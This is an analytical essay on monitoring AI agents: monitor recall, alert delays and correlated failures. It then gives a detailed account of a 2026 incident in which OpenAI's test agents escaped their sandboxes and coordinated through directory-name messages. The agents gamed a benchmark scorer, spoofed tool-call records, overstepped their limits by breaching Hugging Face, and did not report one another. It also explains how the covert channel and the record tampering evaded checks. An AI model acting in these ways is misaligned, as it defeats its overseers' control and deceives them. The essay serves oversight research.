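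With 9.99 million read sessions and a recall of 95%, no detections would mean the rate of bad sessions was below about 1 in 3.2 million. That is strong evidence, but it still allows for up to about three bad sessions in the year, or about six if recall were only 50%. OpenAI's March 2026 statement that it had detected no real sabotage doesn't support a limit of this kind, because the company gave no figure for recall.

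The limit applies only to the traffic the monitor read. The 10,000 unread sessions could have any rate of misbehaviour, whatever the monitor found in the other 9.99 million. Even if the monitor read all 10,000 and found nothing, the rate among them could still be as high as 1 in 3,200, about 32 times the rate in the original example. For a smaller group, the limit is too high to be much use. Finding nothing in the 100 administrator sessions would be compatible with a rate of about 3%.

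The estimate then has to rest mostly on other evidence. Winkler, Smith and Fryback argue in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* that prior information is especially valuable when an event has not yet occurred, and that choosing an upper limit to be conservative may backfire. A developer that treated 3% as its estimate for the administrator sessions would expect three disasters in every 100 sessions, and might neglect a more pressing risk elsewhere. It could instead start from what it knows about the same model in similar work, but this is safe only if the work really is similar. If the developer takes the rate from ordinary coding sessions, it assumes that *k* is 1, which is still in doubt.

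### What happens in thirty minutes

An agent that acts once every ten seconds takes 180 actions in 30 minutes, OpenAI's stated time for getting severe cases to a human reviewer. If it runs ten subagents at the same speed, they take another 1,800. The reviewer then needs more time to understand the case and stop the agent.

The cost of this delay depends on how the damage builds up. Suppose each of the 100 bad sessions in the monitored traffic would do $1,000 of damage, spread evenly over six hours, if nobody stopped it.

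| Time until someone stops the agent | Damage by the 95 flagged sessions | Damage by the 5 missed sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | About $1,300 | $5,000 |
| 30 minutes | About $7,900 | $5,000 |
| 2 hours | About $31,700 | $5,000 |

Once the delay exceeds about 19 minutes, the sessions that the monitor catches do more damage in total than the ones it misses. Faster responses would then help more than better recall. False alerts can lengthen the delay, because a true alert may have to wait behind them. One person on duty could usually keep up with 28 alerts a day, but the developer would need someone on duty at night and at weekends too.

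If the damage comes from a single action, such as a leak of customer records, these figures don't apply, because all 100 sessions do their full damage before anyone can respond.

### When sessions are not independent

A monitor with 95% recall could have a 5% chance of missing any bad session. An agent that misbehaved in five sessions would then go completely unnoticed only about one time in three million. But a monitor could also have 95% recall because it always catches 19 kinds of misbehaviour and never catches a twentieth. An agent could then misbehave in the twentieth way any number of times without being noticed.

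Real monitors probably fall in between. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes a probe that looks for signs that an agent is about to leak information. If the probe had flagged 5% of calls independently, about 69% of episodes would have contained at least one flag. The actual figure was 59%, because flags clustered in the same episodes. Deliberate attacks can produce much stronger clustering. Charnock and colleagues report that in METR's test at Anthropic, simple attempts to trick the monitors worked reliably, even when the monitor had been warned about the attack. If an agent found such a trick, the monitor's recall against it would be close to zero from then on.

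A clean record is also weaker evidence when sessions are not independent. If misbehaviour depends mostly on which model is running, ten million sessions by four models are in some ways closer to four observations than to ten million, and the next model could behave quite differently.

Agents can also affect each other's sessions, so bad sessions aren't always independent. Greenblatt (2026), of the AI safety group Redwood Research, summarises evidence that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used a shared message board in July 2026 to help each other cheat. When one agent's discovery can spread like this, the average number of bad sessions is misleading. An average of 0.1 a year could mean a 1-in-10 chance of one bad session, or a 1-in-10,000 chance of a thousand at once. The second is worse, because a thousand agents working together may do far more than a thousand times the damage of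 one.

The recall figure usually comes from staged cases and may not carry over to real ones. Abbasi and colleagues tested how well detectors transfer between AgentDrift and AgentDojo, two collections of agent sessions with planted attacks. One kind of detector ranked sessions almost perfectly when trained and tested on AgentDojo, but no detector trained on AgentDrift, including that kind, did better than chance on AgentDojo. A language-model monitor trained on neither collection scored attacks above harmless sessions 93% of the time. Monitors like those OpenAI and Anthropic use may therefore be less fragile, but a high score on one set of staged attacks is still weak evidence of how well a monitor will detect a new kind of attack.

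If the invented developer's monitor had a recall of 60% on real misbehaviour, it would miss about 40 bad sessions a year instead of 5. For the gap to contain as many bad sessions as the monitor missed, *k* would then have to be about 400 instead of 50.

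## An incident in traffic the monitor did not read

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their sandboxes and into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). From 8 July until a security alert on 19 July, the agents wrote down what they were doing in traces that no monitor read.

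The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. An agent proves that its attack works by retrieving a string of text called a flag. OpenAI had turned off some of its safeguards to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, read some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI says none of its own customers' data was affected.

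### Two months of warnings

The agents got out through Artifactory, a package server that OpenAI hosted so agents could install software without direct access to the internet. Many agents shared it, so one agent could find what another had left there. The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
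|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note on the package server during training, asking others for a missing file | |
| 26 May | They used the server to reach the internet | Around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | They gained administrator rights over the server | A security tool raised an alert on 27 June. On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
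| 4–7 July | Their heavy use took the server down | An alert on 5 July led OpenAI to the compromised server. It rebuilt the server, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 8–10 July | They set up a new message board, got back onto the internet and found leaked Hugging Face credentials | |
| 11–13 July | They broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July |
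| 19 July | They gained administrator rights over an OpenAI research cluster | A security alert led OpenAI to the agents. It connected them to Hugging Face the next day |

None of the three alerts came from reading the agents' reasoning. The 27 June alert was about scanning inside the research network, the 5 July alert followed the server's failure, and the 19 July alert was about unusual use of accounts.

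On 27 June, responders correctly traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as an improvised message board and as a route through the network. Yet OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July, more than a week later, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or understand what the communication between agents meant. Rebuilding the server erased the board only as a side effect, and the agents had a new one within a day of the restart.

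### Outside the 99.9%

In March, OpenAI had reported that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. ExploitGym runs are research evaluations, so they didn't count towards that total, and the figure could have remained accurate while tens of thousands of agents worked unmonitored. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitoring of reasoning had focused on internal coding rather than research. It was also monitoring many of its training runs, but it doesn't say in its August post whether these included the runs in which the first message board appeared. In the same post, it describes the earlier coverage of coding agents less precisely, as "a significant majority".

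The unread sessions were also unusually likely to go wrong. Of the 898 tasks, 198 were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and many ExploitGym tasks are impossible to solve in the required way. Those 198 made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and allowed some agents far more reasoning than its customers get. The longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and find the board.

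Each of these choices made sense for measuring what a model can do, but together they put the riskiest work in traffic that nobody had connected to the monitor, much like the ticket company's 400 trial sessions.

About 700 agents joined the attack. If "tens of thousands" means between 10,000 and 100,000, that is between 0.7% and 7% of the agents launched. The hypothetical developer in the earlier example had one bad session in 100,000 in its monitored traffic, so the rate here was 700 to 7,000 times as high. OpenAI hasn't published the real rate for its monitored traffic, and these were not 700 independent failures, since most of the agents joined after others had shown them how. Even so, the gap would be substantial under any plausible numbers.

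### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited outsiders to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days on site over three visits, and they report their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The investigators began with about 80 session records and had about 285 by the end of their first visit. These turned out to contain only around 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 records found by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. This brought the total to about 1,300. To test whether this set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They found the exact action for 93 messages and the likely author of six more, and concluded that they had slightly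 over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

About 1,200 agents had used the board between 8 and 13 July, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to find out how ExploitGym's scorer worked so that they could fool it. They had already found how to calculate the flags without attacking anything. But they had read the benchmark's paper and expected the scorer to check their session records and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's version did not check the records, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they had.

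METR worked on its usual terms, receiving no payment but free use of the models, worth about $400,000 in this case. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it set the dates. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked METR to look only at 7 to 13 July. The formal period began on 26 June, but virtually all the records METR received were from 7 July or later. The scope excluded OpenAI's response and the effectiveness of its safeguards. Readers therefore depend on OpenAI's own account of the decision to let the run continue on 27 June.

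### Messages in directory names

The package server let agents create directories. An agent would write its message as the name of a new directory, and any agent that listed the directories could read it. The agents also shared files this way, usually by encoding them in base64 and splitting them across hundreds or thousands of directory names. About 87% of the 1.2 million entries the investigators analysed were pieces of files.

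Creating a directory is an ordinary action, and the agents could do it with the permissions they needed to install software. A filter for forbidden commands would have had nothing to match. The long names might have looked suspicious to a monitor that read only actions, but a single one could easily pass for a test.

The reasoning traces were far more explicit. The agent that started the main board wrote that it "Could communicate via cache names!" Another wrote "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board" when it found the board. Many agents also recognised that they were breaking the rules. One wrote that attacking outside infrastructure "is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it", and decided to continue.

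OpenAI could not have relied on the agents to report each other. A few agents refused to take part or limited what they did, but none told a person. Wijk and colleagues searched all the records and found between three and six agents that had considered raising the alarm, but none of them had tried. One thought it wasn't its task to report exposed credentials. Others saw no way to reach anybody and didn't look for one.

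The agents often thought about getting past automatic security checks, such as a scanner that rejected files containing access tokens. They rarely thought about hiding from people, and the investigators found no evidence that the agents tried to disguise their reasoning. One agent suggested that its thoughts might not be logged. The investigators aren't sure why the agents were so unconcerned, but one possibility they raise is that OpenAI tries not to train its models on their reasoning traces, so the agents had not learned to treat their traces as affecting their score. If so, the policy that Baker and colleagues recommended in 2025 helped preserve the evidence, even though nobody was reading it at the time.

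### When the record shows a different command

The agents focused much more on changing the record of their actions. They expected a scorer to read it, so they looked for ways to make a stolen flag appear to come from a legitimate attack. On 9 July they learned to add false text to the result of a tool call. By 11 July they could make one command appear in the record while the machine ran another.

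Wijk and colleagues found altered tool calls in at least 96 session records, or about 7%. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL" and then waited. Instead, it returned "SPOOFTEST" immediately, because the machine had run something else. All the cases they found were small, easily recognised tests like this one.

The technique would be a serious problem for a monitor if an agent used it in earnest. The ticket company's record might show the refund test running and passing when the agent had actually sent a command to the customer database. A monitor that read only tool calls would find nothing to flag. But the agent would first have to set up the substitution, which leaves visible steps in the record. The agents in July also discussed the technique at length in their traces. A monitor that detected the set-up could treat everything recorded after it as unreliable.

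The investigators might easily have missed the tampering. Their first search for deception did not detect it. They learned of it only on their third visit, after following up on that search and then running another specifically for altered records. Even that search missed some cases, including one by the agent that had started the board, so the 7% is probably too low.

OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately receive. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 records, which OpenAI itself supplied. Perhaps the graders and monitors use different logs. Or perhaps OpenAI means that the logs correctly preserved the command each agent requested and the text that came back. In that case no agent had changed the logs, but they would still give a monitor a false picture of what the machine had done.

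The two groups were not in a position to check the same things.

| Question | OpenAI | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Do the session records contain false results? | Could compare them with other logs from its systems | Found at least 96 records that do |
| Did false results reach its graders and monitors? | Could inspect what these receive | Had no direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| Did any agent edit its record afterwards? | Could examine the whole period | Found no successful case up to 13 July, and had no session records from later |
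| Did agents tamper with records during training? | Could review the training runs | Out of scope |

The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was not part of their job. So they neither confirm nor dispute the statement about the logs.

The evidence is weakest for the days after 13 July. By 19 July, agents had administrator rights over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, which could have given them new ways to alter records. OpenAI copied the message board for the investigators on 20 July. The investigators think it unlikely that agents had materially changed the board by then, but they can't rule this out. OpenAI's statement covers only the attempts OpenAI observed.

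### Would the new monitor have raised the alarm?

OpenAI claims that if its current monitoring had been running in July, it would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI doesn't specify which activity would have triggered the page, but its timeline narrows the possibilities.

The agents found the leaked Hugging Face credentials at 09:41 UTC on 10 July. They first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 the next day, and first ran a command on one at 16:07. If the breach began with the first command, a page about the credentials would have come 30 hours before it. If it began with the first extraction of secrets, the page would have come only 19 hours before. To give more warning, the monitor would have had to flag something earlier, such as the message board or the escapes from the sandbox on 9 July.

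Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted there, so the monitor would have had many opportunities to flag one. If it had only a 10% chance of flagging each agent, and these chances were independent, it would have missed all 53 only 0.4% of the time. The chances wouldn't be independent, because the agents were doing similar things. But given what the agents wrote, it is hard to imagine a competent monitor finding nothing wrong in any of their traces.

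In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran auto-review, its pre-action check, on a set of sessions from the incident. Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every session tested. It doesn't read the agent's hidden reasoning, so the commands must have looked suspicious even without it.

But a rerun can't show how the agents would have responded to being blocked. They were persistent, and hundreds of them shared whatever worked, so if an action got through once, the others could soon have learned of it. OpenAI's August reports don't give the number of sessions it tested or the number of harmless actions that auto-review would also have flagged.

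Hindsight is a bigger problem for the claim about the monitor. OpenAI says that during its investigation it improved the monitor's recall specifically for the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident, so the monitor should be expected to do well on that incident. It would be more informative to run the 7 July version of the monitor on these sessions, or the new version on an incident its developers had never seen. The result also may not carry over to newer models. The July agents kept almost nothing out of their reasoning, but in OpenAI's own tests Astra was much better at doing so than its predecessors.

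Küsters raises a different objection in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, that detecting misbehaviour in one session is not the same as raising a useful alert across millions. This is especially difficult in ExploitGym, where the agents are supposed to attack software and the monitor has to tell permitted attacks from forbidden ones. If it had wrongly flagged 1% of 30,000 sessions, the security team would have had 300 false alarms to deal with that week. OpenAI hasn't said how many other alerts its monitor would have sent.

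Küsters concludes that reading reasoning offers little practical protection. That seems too pessimistic for this case, because hundreds of agents described the same attack within a few days. A team that received many similar alerts about one message board would probably have noticed the pattern. But without knowing how many false alarms there were, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how clearly the pattern would have stood out.

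Even a timely page might not have stopped the agents, because earlier warnings didn't. The 27 June alert came two weeks before the intrusion, far more notice than the new monitor would have given, and the people who investigated it understood what the agents were doing. A page from a monitor that reads reasoning might have been more persuasive, because an agent's written plan to use someone else's credentials is harder to dismiss than a report of network scanning. OpenAI claims only that the page would have gone out, which is believable. Whether the page would have prevented the breach depends on what the person who received it was expected to do.

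California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). Küsters thinks the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules of the EU's AI Act, which exempts testing before a product reaches the market. If so, regulators would have the same blind spot as OpenAI did.

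### A duty to pause

In its technical report, OpenAI sets the goal of monitoring the reasoning in every workload that connects a model to tools. By 26 August, the company required this monitoring for all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra-class models, it also required monitoring of all other tool use. In November, OpenAI said it was monitoring all internal uses involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

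This is a much better denominator than coding traffic, since an agent can do little damage without tools. It would have included the ExploitGym runs. But "all" is hard to verify from the monitor's own records, because a set-up that never sends the monitor anything doesn't appear in them. OpenAI would have to compare those records with an independent list of running agents, such as the logs of the computers that run its models.

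Under the new rules, the system is also meant to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and responders can end the experiment. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

So an hour or more could pass between the agent's action and the pause. In July, the agents posted Hugging Face's production credentials on their message board 26 minutes after first extracting secrets. They went from running code on one server to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. With an hour's delay, the pause would have come too late to keep the credentials private, but early enough to prevent most of what followed.

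The duty to pause may be the most valuable of these changes. On 27 June, the responders apparently needed a reason to stop the run. The new rule would have made pausing the default, and they had no reason to let the run continue, because they had already confirmed that the agents were misusing the server. But the rule would have helped only if somebody had classed the alert as severe, and alerts about network scanning don't always look severe.

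The rule will also be disruptive if there are many false alarms, because each one could interrupt an experiment that runs on thousands of processors. Staff may come under pressure to clear alerts quickly or to reserve the top category for obvious disasters. To rely less on staff being alert and available, OpenAI is building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody answers a page, and tools to halt every evaluation of a given type at once.

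Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI accepted this overhead partly because of the incident. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that Astra might reach the company's critical threshold for hacking ability.

Other changes limit what an agent could do if the monitor failed to catch it. OpenAI removed Artifactory from the research environment involved, and now runs high-risk code in more isolated sandboxes with tighter limits on network access. It also found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when given the instructions and software that its public products use. But adding them might make ExploitGym less useful for measuring what a model could do for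 someone who removed those instructions.

### Models that investigate models

In October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described the resulting system as having four automated layers: probes of the model's activations, a model that reviews sessions, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. People then respond. OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, has testers try to defeat it, and audits current traffic.

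With this much traffic, a company has little choice but to let models do most of the reading. Many of the session records were millions of tokens long, and three people could not have read even a small fraction of them in six days, so the outside investigators also relied on models. Their agents, running GPT-5.6 Sol, produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that some of this work was poor. One of their agents left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and it took them some time to notice. Another invented differences between two sets of records. Their agents often failed to highlight the most important findings, and tended to accept the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent in the incident had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with an innocent description. The analysis didn't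 make clear that this was malicious or deceptive.

The investigators believe that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They also worried that reading the records might have encouraged GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, to side with the agents in them. They didn't catch it lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

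OpenAI's investigative agent may have an easier job if it usually starts from one flagged session instead of 1,300. But the July attack was spread over many sessions. One agent found the leaked credentials, others worked on ways into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds more joined in from separate sandboxes. A monitor that reads sessions one at a time could flag several of these steps, and someone would still have to work out that they belonged to one attack. OpenAI could test for this by splitting a simulated attack across sessions and checking whether the person on call receives one connected case or a dozen minor ones.
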